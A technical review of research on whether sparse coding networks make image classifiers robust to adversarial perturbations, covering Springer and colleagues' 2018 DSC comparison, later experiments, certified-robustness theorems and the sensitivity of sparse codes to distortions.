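Springer and colleagues split the photographs into 4,519 for training, 1,094 for validation and 150 for the final tests. The test set contained 75 photographs of Halle Berry and 75 of other people.

The convolutional networks were the standard designs ResNet50, InceptionV3, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. Springer and colleagues started each one from weights learned on ImageNet and trained it further on the new task. The DSC network produces a code but no label, so they added a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, and gave it the activations of all 512 P1 neurons.

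The 2018 comparison used three altered copies of the test photographs. The first came from an adversarial attack on DenseNet that repeats the fast gradient sign step several times. This is a white-box attack for DenseNet and a transfer attack for every other network. The only limit the method section gives for the perturbation is a "sufficiently small" l-infinity norm. The second copy had added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation, to check whether any disturbance of that size would hide the features a network needs. The third copy was low-pass filtered by shrinking the photographs and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail.

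### How far the representations moved

The comparison used each network's last hidden layer, which is P1 for DSC. Springer and colleagues divided the average difference between the original and altered activations by the average standard deviation of the activations. They define the measure in words. A natural way to write it is

δ = meanᵢₖ |φₖ(xᵢ′) − φₖ(xᵢ)| / meanₖ sₖ

where xᵢ′ is the altered version of photograph xᵢ, φₖ is the activation of neuron k, and sₖ is the standard deviation of that activation across photographs. Multiplying all activations by a constant has no effect on the result. A value of 0.05 means that the average change is a twentieth of the amount by which activations typically vary.

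| Network | Adversarial images | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Inception | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| VGG | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| MobileNet | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| DSC | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DenseNet is missing because the attack used its gradients. Under the adversarial images, MobileNet's representation moved about 14 times as far as DSC's, ResNet's about nine times as far, and Inception's only 1.6 times as far. MobileNet's therefore moved 8.5 times as far as Inception's, although both networks are convolutional. Sparse coding can't explain that difference, since neither network uses it, and whatever does explain it might also account for part of DSC's low score.

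The measure may also favour sparse codes, because replacing a photograph with an unrelated one can change a rarely active neuron's activation by fewer standard deviations. If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, the average change is 1.13 standard deviations. A neuron that has a value of 1 for a fifth of photographs and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Its values for two unrelated photographs differ 32% of the time, so the average change is 0.32, or 0.8 standard deviations. If the neuron is active for only 5% of photographs, the average change is 0.44 standard deviations.

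Kim and colleagues report that about 20% of the P1 neurons in the DSC network were active on average. If these neurons behaved like the one in the example, DSC's score of 0.05 would be 6% of the change that an unrelated photograph causes. If Inception's activations followed a bell curve, its 0.08 would be 7%. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but the example shows that the gap between Inception and DSC could disappear with a different denominator. The gap between DSC and the other three networks is too large to explain this way, since ResNet's 0.44 would still be 39%.

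### Accuracy and the Halle Berry neuron

Springer and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart and give only one figure in the text, DenseNet's accuracy of zero on its own adversarial images. The other four convolutional networks did significantly worse on the adversarial images than on the original or noisy ones, and also lost accuracy under the low-pass filter. The DSC classifier's accuracy hardly changed under any alteration.

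Each of the 150 test photographs counts for two thirds of a percentage point, so a three-point drop would be only four or five photographs. The sample is big enough to detect the large losses of the convolutional networks but too small to rule out a small loss for DSC.

Neuron 326 was again the best single indicator of Halle Berry. A threshold on it gave an accuracy of nearly 85%, and its weight in the support vector machine was almost twice the next highest positive weight. An accuracy of 85% is informative only on a balanced set like the test photographs, because a classifier that always answered "other" would be right 94% of the time in the full collection.

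Springer and colleagues plotted the activation of neuron 326 for every test photograph, and it changed little under the adversarial perturbation or the low-pass filter. This is useful evidence because an average over 512 neurons can obscure a large change in one of them. If the activation of neuron 326 changed by five standard deviations and the others did not change, δ would be only about 0.01.

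They infer from this stability that any linear classifier that relies heavily on neuron 326 should resist such perturbations. That holds for these perturbations, but a high weight on one stable neuron does not protect a classifier in general, because small changes in many other neurons can add up in the readout, as they do across pixels. Suppose neuron 326 has a weight of 2 and a hundred other neurons each have a weight of 1. If an attacker lowers each of the hundred activations by 0.05, the score falls by 5. Lowering neuron 326's activation from 2 to 0 would reduce the score by only 4.

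Differences between image sources might also explain the low-pass result. Kim and colleagues took the added photographs of Halle Berry from film and image-search sites and the other faces from an existing collection, so the two sets may differ in sharpness or compression. A network that learns from labels can use such differences to separate the classes, and a low-pass filter would then remove part of what it had learned to use. The DSC network learned to reconstruct whole pictures, so it would have been less likely to depend on these differences. The Catwoman pictures suggest that neuron 326 does respond to the face, though there are only a few of them.

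### Displacement and errors

Springer and colleagues present the small displacement as a reason for the DSC classifier's robustness, but their table gives little support for a general link between the two. MobileNet's representation moved by 0.69 under noise and 0.68 under the adversarial images, yet only the adversarial images sharply reduced its accuracy. Inception's representation moved by 0.08 in both cases, and its accuracy also fell significantly only under the adversarial images. So δ does not predict errors even within one network, where training, layer and readout are the same.

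The difference probably comes from the direction of the movement. With two classes, a linear readout depends on a single direction in the representation, so noise can shift the representation a long way without changing the label. The adversarial images were made to raise DenseNet's loss, and the other convolutional networks probably process the photographs similarly enough that part of the movement falls along their own readout directions. Projecting the movement onto the readout direction and dividing by the margin would test this.

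Inception's results also show that a low score does not necessarily protect a network. Its representation was nearly as stable as DSC's (0.08 compared with 0.05), but the transferred images still fooled it much more often than noise did. The experiment does not establish whether DSC kept its labels because its code moved less or because the code moved in a direction that did not affect the readout.

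### Differences other than sparse coding

The DSC classifier differed from the convolutional ones in several ways, including its training data. The convolutional networks had all been trained on ImageNet before being given any of the test task's faces, while the DSC network had been trained only on faces and names. Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that attacks transfer better between networks with the same training data, so a convolutional network trained on different data might also have resisted DenseNet's adversarial images better.

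The training objective also differed. Further training a convolutional network on two classes favors features that distinguish Halle Berry from everyone else. The DSC network had to reconstruct the entire face, which Springer and colleagues argue leads to more general features. An autoencoder also learns by reconstruction but without competition between neurons, so its results would have helped to separate the effect of the objective from that of competition.

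The DSC network was also trained on printed names. A printed name identifies the person and so contains the answer to the task, although Springer and colleagues describe the network's features as general, in contrast to the class-specific features of the convolutional networks. Because P1 encodes both faces and names, the training favours neurons that respond to both a person's face and that person's name. This may have produced neuron 326 and made it stable. A sparse coding network trained only on faces might not develop such a neuron or the same stability.

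Finally, the readouts differed. The support vector machine was trained for a wide margin on a fixed code, while the convolutional networks learned their representation and readout together. A wider margin can keep the label from changing even if the code is no more stable.

### Attacks aimed at the DSC network

The adversarial images in the table were designed for another network, so for DSC they may have been little different from noise. The scores are consistent with this, at 0.05 for the adversarial images and 0.04 for noise of the same size. The table therefore does not estimate the largest movement that a small perturbation can cause in the DSC code.

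Springer and colleagues also attacked the DSC classifier directly. Its gradient is hard to compute because the code is the result of a long recurrent process, so they estimated it by changing one pixel at a time and combining the effects. Adversarial images based on this estimate fooled the classifier. In the introduction, they call the model "immune" to the transferred examples, and in the limitations section they acknowledge that it is vulnerable to direct attack.

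The support vector machine classifies images using only the P1 code, so the successful attack must have moved that code across the decision boundary. Springer and colleagues left the properties of the perturbed images to future work, so the experiment does not establish whether changing DSC's classification takes larger perturbations than changing a convolutional network's.

Estimating gradients this way is slow. In training, Kim and colleagues needed about 6.3 seconds for each pair of pictures, with 400 LCA steps per pair. A photograph has 4,096 pixels, so changing each pixel once would take about seven hours at that speed if the runs were done one after another.

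DenseNet was also the only source of transferred images. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon later found, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label transfer much better when the source network is slightly robust. Resistance to images from one ordinary DenseNet is therefore limited evidence of resistance even to transfer attacks.

### Later experiments

*Transfer Learning using Denoising Auto-Encoders for Cellular-Level Annotation of Tumor in Pathology* (2021), by Strauss and Kenyon, two members of the same group, is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2018 experiment. It compared two networks that mark tumour tissue in microscope slides. One used the code of a convolutional autoencoder trained to remove noise, and the other used a single layer of LCA sparse coding with 512 patterns. Both codes were learned from unlabelled slides in the same collection,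 and the classifiers on top had the same design. This removes several of the differences in the 2018 experiment, including ImageNet training and the printed names.

Each detector's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the detector finds most of the tumour tissue with few false alarms. On a slide not used in training, the denoising detector scored 97% and the sparse coding detector 94%. An attack aimed at the denoising detector lowered its score to 69% but lowered the sparse coding detector's score by only 4 points. An attack aimed at the sparse coding detector lowered its score to 65% but lowered the denoising detector's score by only 6 points. Random noise of the same l2 size had almost no effect on either score.

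Attacks made for either detector failed to transfer to the other, so surviving such an attack does not show that one detector is especially robust. A simpler explanation, which Strauss and Kenyon also give, is that the two detectors rely on different features. This could also be true of DSC and the convolutional networks in the 2018 comparison. However, the test used only one slide and the two attacks used different methods, so the 69% and 65% figures can't be used to rank the detectors.

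Strauss and Kenyon still call the sparse coding detector more robust, because the perturbations that fooled it looked like tissue. But their attack on it changed the active entries of the sparse code and reconstructed an image from the result, so the perturbations were made of dictionary patterns. Many of those patterns resemble cells, so the perturbations would have looked like tissue regardless of what the detector was sensitive to.

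The 2018 comparison did not measure how far the codes moved. Weitzner and Giryes (2023) did measure this for transferred attacks in *On The Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks And Sparse Representations*, and their result suggests that sparse codes are not more stable. They attacked a WideResNet, a convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, then computed sparse codes of the attacked images with a separate network that had learned its own dictionary. In the example they plotted, the attack changed many entries of the code far more than noise of the same size did, especially entries that had been close to zero.

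In the 2018 table, by contrast, transferred attacks moved the DSC code hardly more than noise did. The two results do not directly conflict, because Weitzner and Giryes used a feedforward network trained to approximate sparse codes, whereas DSC runs several LCA layers with feedback, and P1 is the top one. But the approximation alone probably does not explain their result. On artificial data, attacks computed on such a network also disturbed the codes from a standard solver for the l1 objective more than noise did, and LCA minimises the same objective. It is therefore unsafe to assume that sparse codes in general are unaffected by perturbations made for convolutional networks.

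The group also used sparse coding to clean images before a convolutional network classified them. In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 images in which an attacker had changed up to five pixels. The restored accuracy varied little as the share of active patterns fell from about 25% to 3%, but blurring at its best setting restored more.

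*Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* combined sparse coding with a model of the retina and tested each part on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 56.0% to 9.5%. Passing the attacked photographs through the retina model raised it to 30.2%, adding sparse coding raised it to 35.4%, and adding top-down feedback raised it to 35.7%. Most of the gain came from the retina model, and feedback added only three correct classifications per thousand photographs. This is weak evidence against the argument that feedback makes deep sparse coding robust, because the classifier received a cleaned image instead of the sparse code, and the attack targeted ResNet50 without the cleaning stage. Neither filtering experiment measured how far a code moved, so neither replicates the 2018 result.

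### A fairer comparison

A repeat of the comparison that isolated the effect of sparse coding would give every network the same photographs, training objective and kind of readout. The feedforward autoencoder from 2017 is a natural starting point. Removing feedback from the DSC network, and then removing the inhibition between neurons while keeping the dictionary and threshold, would show which part of the design matters. Either all the networks should be trained with names or none should. The tests should leave names out either way, because an unaltered name would help keep the P1 code stable while the face changed.

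Each network should also face attacks designed for it, including ones that maximise the change in its representation, with perturbation size measured in the same norm. Transfer attacks should be tested in both directions and between DSC networks with different starting weights. Springer and colleagues asked whether adversarial images transfer from one DSC model to another. If they do, an attacker could train a substitute DSC network and attack the original without access to it.

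The representation's movement should be compared with both the distance between unrelated photographs and the distance between classes, so that the choice of denominator doesn't favor a sparse code. Measuring movement along the readout's direction too would show whether the label is stable because the code is stable. Several training runs and more than one task would be needed to separate the effect of the design from chance. The main obstacle is computing time, since Kim and colleagues' DSC network took roughly 500 times as long as their autoencoder, which processed a pair of pictures in about 0.012 seconds.

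## Conditions under which a sparse code is guaranteed to be stable

The 2018 experiment measured how far a code moved under a few chosen perturbations. A theorem can cover every perturbation up to a given size, but only for images and dictionaries that meet its conditions. Below, ε is the maximum l2 norm of the perturbation, unless another norm is named.

### Data assumed to be sparse

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, assume that every clean image is exactly Φa, where Φ is a known dictionary and a is a true code with at most k nonzero entries. An attacker adds a perturbation of length at most ε. The classifier then looks for the sparsest code â whose reconstruction lies within ε of the perturbed image. The true code's reconstruction also lies within ε of it, so the two reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. The codes themselves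 differ in at most 2k entries. If no combination of 2k patterns comes close to cancelling out, codes with similar reconstructions must be similar, and

‖â − a‖₂ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − η₂ₖ)

Here η₂ₖ is 0 if the patterns in every group of 2k are perpendicular to each other, and it approaches 1 as some combination of them comes closer to cancelling. Combining this with the margin inequality gives a perturbation size below which the label cannot change. The recovered code can use some wrong patterns without changing the label, as long as it stays close enough to the true code.

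The assumption is hard to verify because nobody knows the true code of a photograph. A learned dictionary reconstructs photographs only approximately, and a good reconstruction does not prove that the image was built from the dictionary's patterns. The theorem also takes the dictionary and the readout as given, so it does not cover errors in learning them.

Finding the sparsest code is usually impractical, so Romano and colleagues also analysed two methods that networks can run. One is the feedforward layer with a threshold, and the other minimises the l1 objective, as the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) does. The l1 guarantee covers codes with at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ) active patterns, where μ is the largest overlap between any two patterns. If μ is 0.1, the limit is three active patterns, however unequal their amounts. At the same μ, the feedforward guarantee covers up to five if the amounts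 are equal and the perturbation is tiny, but it does not cover any image in which one amount is ten times another. The two-pattern network described earlier has a μ of 0.6, so its l1 limit is 0.89, and the guarantee does not cover even a code with one active pattern.

The guarantees weaken quickly with depth. In a stack of l1 layers, each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 times the square root of the number of active patterns in a patch. With four active patterns per patch, the bound grows by a factor of 15 per layer and 3,375 over three layers.

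Romano and colleagues compared the two methods experimentally. On artificial data with 100 dimensions and 40 patterns, both resisted the fast gradient sign method about equally well. With 150 patterns, which overlap more, the feedforward guarantee fell to zero and the l1 method was clearly more robust. The l1 networks were also more robust to the same attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For each dataset, the two networks had the same number of trainable weights and both learned from labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of competition between neurons better than the 2018 experiment did. The evidence is still limited because the attack took only one step and each network learned its own dictionary. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not fully apply to these networks, since real images violate some of the assumptions.

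### The encoder gap

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) replaces the assumption about the data with a number computable from an image's code. The classifier finds this code by minimising the l1 objective, allowing negative coefficients, and passes it to a linear readout.

Let r = x − Φa be the residual, the part of the image that the code leaves unreconstructed. At the minimum, every active pattern has an overlap with r of exactly λ in absolute value, and every inactive pattern has an overlap of at most λ. The difference

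λ − |dᵢ·r|

is therefore zero for an active pattern. For an inactive one, it is the amount by which the overlap must grow before the pattern can switch on. In an LCA network, dᵢ·r is the internal state of an inactive neuron, so the difference is the distance between that state and the threshold.

The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest of these differences. If τₛ is 0.3, all but s of the patterns are at least 0.3 away from switching on. In the two-pattern network, the image d₁ leaves neuron 2 with a state of 0.06. The threshold is 0.1, so τ₁ is 0.04.

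The number s can be larger than the number of active patterns. Suppose a code has ten active patterns, an eleventh is 0.001 from switching on, and all the others are at least 0.2 away. Then τ₁₀ is 0.001, but τ₁₁ is at least 0.2. If s is 11, the guarantee still holds when the eleventh pattern switches on or off.

### The restricted isometry constant

The restricted isometry constant ηₛ measures how nearly orthogonal small groups of patterns are. It is the smallest number for which

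(1 − ηₛ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Φz‖₂² ≤ (1 + ηₛ)‖z‖₂²

holds for every vector z with at most s nonzero entries. If the constant is small, two codes that use the same s patterns are about as far apart as their reconstructions. If it is close to 1, two very different codes can give almost the same reconstruction. For two patterns with an overlap of 0.6, η₂ is 0.6. A dictionary that contains the same pattern twice has an η₂ of 1, and the guarantee then fails for any s of 2 or more.

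Computing ηₛ exactly is impractical for a large dictionary because it requires checking every group of s patterns. A dictionary of 256 patterns has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. Sulam and colleagues therefore use an upper bound called the Babel function. For each pattern, they add up its s − 1 largest overlaps with other patterns, then take the largest of these sums. A cruder bound is (s − 1)μ. One of their artificial dictionaries had a μ of only 0.054, but this bound still exceeds 1 once s reaches 20.

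### The stability lemma

The lemma of Sulam and colleagues states that if τₛ(x) > 2ε, then

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε / √(1 − ηₛ)  for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where φ(x) is the sparse code of x. The argument starts from the fact that the reconstruction never moves further than the image does. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change a pattern's overlap with the residual by at most 2ε: up to ε directly, and up to ε by changing the reconstruction. If the gap is larger than 2ε, all the patterns outside a fixed group of s stay off. The clean and perturbed codes then use only patterns from that group, and their reconstructions are at most ε apart. The definition of ηₛ turns this into a limit on the distance between the codes.

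The condition on the gap is stricter than necessary. The residual is the point nearest to the image among all points whose overlap with every pattern is at most λ in absolute value. These points form a convex set, and moving an image by ε moves the nearest point in a convex set by at most ε, so a gap larger than ε would be enough. In the two-pattern network, the lemma covers perturbations of the image d₁ up to almost 0.02, but neuron 2 switches on only when the perturbation reaches 0.05.

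The code can, by contrast, move as far as the lemma's limit on movement. When η₂ is 0.6, the lemma implies that the code can move at most 1/√0.4, or about 1.58, times as far as the image. In the two-pattern network, the code moves exactly that far when both neurons are active and the image changes along d₁ − d₂.

Since √(1 − ηₛ) is never above 1, the limit is never below ε. The lemma therefore cannot show that a sparse code moves less than the image, or less than the representation in a convolutional network. The limit is lowest when the patterns are perpendicular. Neurons then don't inhibit each other, so an LCA network computes the same code as a feedforward layer with the same patterns and threshold. The lemma therefore doesn't show any gain in stability from competition between neurons, which is the main difference between the two designs.

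### The certificate

With a margin of m and a largest distance of D between the weight vectors of two classes, the label cannot change under any perturbation of length up to

min{ τₛ/2, m√(1 − ηₛ)/D }

The first term limits the input change so that the other patterns stay switched off, and the second limits it so that the code doesn't cross the readout's boundary. With a gap of 0.3, a constant of 0.19, a margin of 0.4 and a weight distance of 3, the first term is 0.15 and the second is 0.4 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.12. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.12. If the patterns overlap more and the constant rises to 0.84, while the gap and margin stay the same, the second term becomes 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, and the radius falls to about 0.053.

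Raising s increases the gap, but it can also increase the constant. Sulam and colleagues calculate the radius for every s and keep the largest radius, which is valid because the certificate holds for each s separately.

They tested the certificate on artificial data with 120 patterns in 100 dimensions. As the theorem guarantees, projected gradient descent changed no labels within the smallest certified radius. Accuracy began to fall only at somewhat larger perturbations.

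### The sparsity penalty

No gap can exceed λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2. This limit is 0.1 when λ is 0.2, and 0.15 when λ is 0.3. The theory assumes that images have a length of at most 1, so these limits are 10% and 15% of the maximum length.

Raising λ allows larger gaps but makes the code a poorer description of the image. Once λ is larger than the image's overlap with every pattern, the code is all zeros and useless for classification. Even at smaller values, raising λ can reduce the margin by removing differences between classes, so a larger gap does not always mean a larger certified radius.

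Sulam and colleagues measured positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They used penalties from 0.10 to 0.50 for MNIST, but only from 0.05 to 0.10 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 penalties limit any certified radius on that dataset to between 0.025 and 0.05. They did not report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Sulam and colleagues trained two sparse coding classifiers on MNIST, one with a λ of 0.2 and one with a λ of 0.3, and tested them on 200 digits. Each dictionary had 256 patterns, and the training objective penalised overlaps between these patterns.

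The alternative was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. The more consistent the labels are, the larger the radius it certifies. Sulam and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations of up to 0.10. They describe the certified accuracy of the two methods as comparable, and show it as curves for radii up to 0.15 without listing percentages. The higher penalty allowed larger certified radii but made the classifier less accurate.

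Their certificate takes much less computation and holds with certainty, while the smoothing certificate had a 0.01% chance of being wrong, but smoothing works for any classifier. The experiment compares two ways of certifying a label, so it does not show whether sparse coding is more robust than a convolutional network. The dictionary was also an easy case, because with 256 patterns for 784 pixels, all the patterns could in principle be perpendicular, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary.

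Sulam and colleagues also bounded how much the average loss under the worst perturbation can differ between training images and new ones. For n training images, d pixels and p patterns, the bound is roughly the largest possible loss times √((d + 1)p/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For this dictionary and all 60,000 MNIST training images, the square root is about 1.8, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and gives no information about this classifier.

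### Sparse local Lipschitz predictors

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the argument to other kinds of representation. A representation map is sparse local Lipschitz at an image if there are a radius R, a factor L and a set of inactive units with two properties. For every perturbation of length up to R, the units in that set stay inactive, and the representation moves at most L times as far as the image. For a linear readout with weight matrix A, the label is then safe up to

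min{ R, m / (2‖A‖₂L) }

where ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. In sparse coding, R is half the encoder gap and L is 1/√(1 − ηₛ). Muthukumar and Sulam describe the 2020 certificate as a special case of theirs.

Ordinary networks that set negative values to zero also have this property. If a neuron's weighted input is −0.6 and its weight vector has length 2, the layer's input must move by at least 0.3 before the neuron can become active. For smaller movements, the calculation can leave out the neuron's row in the weight matrix and the column that carries its output to the next layer. The smaller matrices stretch vectors by no more than the full ones, and often by less. Multiplying their largest stretching factors gives L for the whole network.

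Leaving out more neurons lowers L but also reduces R, because some of those neurons are closer to switching on. The method searches for the best compromise for each image. In a small network trained on MNIST, at most half the neurons in each layer were active for any test image. In typical settings, the resulting L was two to three times smaller than the bound from the full matrices.

This result weakens the case for sparse coding as a special source of stability. An ordinary feedforward network has the same kind of guarantee, also because inactive units stay inactive under small changes. Muthukumar and Sulam expect convolutional networks to have the property too, but left the calculation for future work.

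### Sparse principal components

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* derives certificates for a linear method. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises an image as a few weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to preserve as much variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA forces most of the weights in each sum to zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 5% of the weights were nonzero, so each sum used about 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

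Sparse PCA has sparse weights, but its representation is usually not sparse. It computes a value for every component from every image using the same matrix W, so it has no competition, threshold or encoder gap. In sparse coding, the active patterns depend on the image, and each pattern may cover many pixels.

For two classes and readout weights u, the l-infinity certificate described earlier gives a radius of the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. The l2 certificate uses ‖Wᵀu‖₂ instead. The paper argues that sparse weights reduce both norms, but the case is stronger for l-infinity. Each component's weight vector has an l2 length of 1 in both methods, so sparsity doesn't reduce that length. But its absolute weights can sum to 28 (√784) if all the pixels contribute, and only to about 6.3 if 39 do. Ordinary PCA's components are perpendicular, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂. Sparse components may overlap, which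 can make the norm larger.

The experiments fit this pattern. Under the fast gradient sign method with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. The two methods performed similarly on MNIST under small l2 perturbations, but sparse PCA did better under larger ones. These tests used a readout with two hidden layers, so the exact certificates do not apply to them, and the paper reports no certified accuracies.

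### Assumptions that can be checked

The following table shows which of these quantities can be calculated for a trained model.

| Assumption or quantity | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|
| Every clean image is exactly sparse in the dictionary | No, because the true codes are unknown |
| Encoder gap | Yes, from the clean image and its code |
| Restricted isometry constant | Only through an upper bound, for large dictionaries |
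| Margin and weight distance | Yes |
| Distance of a feedforward neuron from switching on | Yes, from its input and weights |
| Norms for sparse PCA with a linear readout | Yes |

None of these checks requires running an attack. But the encoder gap requires the code to be the true minimum of the objective, so an LCA simulation that stops early can give a misleading value. The upper bound on the restricted isometry constant can also be too loose to use, because the certificate gives no guarantee if the bound reaches 1, even if the true constant is lower.

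Convolutional dictionaries, such as those in the deep sparse coding (DSC) network of 2018, make the last problem worse because each pattern appears at many positions. If a pattern has an overlap of 0.8 with its copies one pixel to the left and right, the Babel function is already at least 1.6 for groups of three. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap condition may be too strict for such dictionaries. None of these theorems covers the DSC network's top-down feedback or the internal states it passes between layers, so they don't guarantee the small movements that Springer and colleagues measured.

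## Why sparse codes can be more sensitive than the image itself

The stability lemma of Sulam and colleagues allows a sparse code to change more than the image does. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, Luther and Seung (2022) showed that this can happen with handwritten digits. Their codes were also more sensitive to slight warps, which don't change which digit is shown, than to changes towards a different digit.

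### Distortions, swaps and noise

Luther and Seung learned a dictionary of 784 patterns from 50,000 MNIST digits for each of five values of the sparsity penalty λ, from 0.03 to 3. Each code therefore has as many entries as the image has pixels. The patterns were small spots and strokes at the lowest penalty and whole digits at the highest. The researchers then froze each dictionary and ran up to 200,000 more steps until the codes were almost exactly optimal. They used a standard solver instead of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) and allowed negative amounts, but the objective was otherwise the same.

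They then measured the code's gain for random noise, distortions and swaps, using 4,000 samples. The distortions warped the digit elastically, with random displacements of typically a quarter of a pixel. The swaps moved the image towards another randomly chosen image, usually of a different digit. Gain is relative to the size of the change, so the three kinds of change can be compared even if their sizes differ. If the pixels themselves were the representation, the gain would be 1 for all three.

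The sparse codes were most sensitive to distortions, then to swaps, and least sensitive to noise. Distortions had a higher gain than swaps at all five penalties, and the difference was clearest at the three middle values. Raising the penalty made the codes less sensitive to noise. A digit classifier needs codes that are more sensitive to swaps than to distortions, since it should respond to a change of digit and ignore distortions.

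The comparison was a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 784 units, trained to label the digits. It reached 97.7% accuracy on digits not used in training, and its hidden layer was less sensitive to distortions than to swaps. This is unsurprising because the network, unlike the dictionary, learned from labels. The experiment therefore does not show that sparse coding is worse than other methods that learn without labels. It also did not include a convolutional network.

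Both representations were more sensitive to distortions than to noise, so both would probably score above 1 on the index of Petrini and colleagues, as a simple fully connected network did after training.

The measurement has two weaknesses. First, it covers only infinitesimal changes, so the swap gain describes how the code responds to a tiny change towards another digit, not the distance between the codes of two digits. Luther and Seung state that larger changes gave similar results but do not show the data. Second, the warps were smaller than a pixel, and Petrini and colleagues found that results in this range can depend on how the software estimates values between pixels. Errors in those estimates could add fine detail to the image, and sparse codes are very sensitive to some kinds of fine detail.

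### The gain when the active patterns stay the same

A small enough change to the image normally leaves the same patterns active. Let Φ₊ contain only those patterns, let a₊ hold their amounts, and let s hold the signs of the amounts. At the minimum of the objective, each active pattern's overlap with the unreconstructed part of the image equals λ times its sign:

Φ₊ᵀ(x − Φ₊a₊) = λs

Solving for the amounts gives

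a₊ = (Φ₊ᵀΦ₊)⁻¹(Φ₊ᵀx − λs)

If the image changes by δ, the code therefore changes by

Δa₊ = (Φ₊ᵀΦ₊)⁻¹Φ₊ᵀδ

The penalty λ has dropped out. It affects the gain only by influencing which patterns the dictionary contains and which of them are active.

The gains follow from the singular values of Φ₊. If changing the code by one unit in some direction changes the reconstruction by σ, then the code has to change by 1/σ to follow a one-unit change in the image along the corresponding direction. When σ is small, the patterns combined along that direction of the code nearly cancel out, so the network has to change their amounts a lot to alter the reconstruction slightly.

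Any part of the change perpendicular to all the active patterns has a gain of zero, which explains the low sensitivity to noise. For the first MNIST digit, 122 patterns were active, which leaves 662 of the 784 dimensions with no effect on the code. Noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, so on average 84% of its squared length falls in those 662.

### Two overlapping patterns

For two active patterns with an overlap of c, the singular values are √(1 − c) along their difference and √(1 + c) along their sum. The sparse code's gains are the reciprocals of these values:

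1/√(1 − c) along d₁ − d₂, and 1/√(1 + c) along d₁ + d₂

A feedforward layer with the same patterns and threshold has no inhibition, so an input change δ changes its code by Φ₊ᵀδ, and its gains are the singular values of Φ₊. The table compares the two networks when both patterns are active.

| Overlap | Sparse code, along difference | Feedforward, along difference | Sparse code, along sum | Feedforward, along sum |
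|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| 0.975 | 6.32 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

With an overlap of 0.6, as in the two-pattern network described earlier, competition lowers the gain along the sum from 1.26 to 0.79 and raises the gain along the difference from 0.63 to 1.58. As the overlap approaches 1, the gain along the difference grows without limit, while the gain along the sum never falls below 0.71. At an overlap of exactly 1, the patterns are identical and the code is no longer unique. Luther and Seung describe high sensitivity as a milder form of this non-uniqueness. Their MNIST codes were unique because no two patterns in the dictionary had an overlap above 0.9.

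The increase also outweighs the reduction on average. With an overlap of 0.6, the root-mean-square gain over the two directions is 1.25 for the sparse code and 1 for the feedforward layer. The same holds for larger groups, because the squared singular values of patterns of length 1 always average 1, so their reciprocals average at least 1. If both networks have the same active patterns, competition therefore cannot reduce the average response to random changes. It makes a code more stable under noise only by switching patterns off, as in the earlier example where the image d₁ changed by 0.1d₂ and neuron 2 was inactive at first.

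### Why distortions fall in sensitive directions

A distortion moves strokes, and adding the difference between two similar patterns to an image often does the same. For example, in a row of three pixels, pattern A covers the first two with a value of 0.71 each and pattern B covers the last two with the same values, so their overlap is 0.5. A stroke halfway between them uses equal amounts of both. Shifting the stroke to the right moves brightness from the first pixel to the third, which is a change along B − A with a gain of 1.41. Brightening the whole stroke is a change along A + B with a gain of 0.82. The code therefore changes more under a shift than under a brightness change of the same l2 size.

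In the MNIST dictionary, the most similar patterns did look like distorted versions of each other. Luther and Seung tested this by dividing the sum of a pattern's pixel values by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all values are positive and 0 if positive and negative values cancel. Over ten pairs with high overlap, the ratio averaged 0.66 for the patterns and 0.09 for their differences. Adding a difference therefore mostly moves ink, while adding a pattern mostly adds or removes it.

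*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018) gives a reason to expect such patterns. It treats the dictionary as samples from a smooth range, such as the positions an edge can take. Since real edges also fall between the sampled positions, the code has to mix neighbouring patterns. Luther and Seung add that if the neighbours overlap, the mixture changes quickly as the edge moves.

### Cancellation among many patterns

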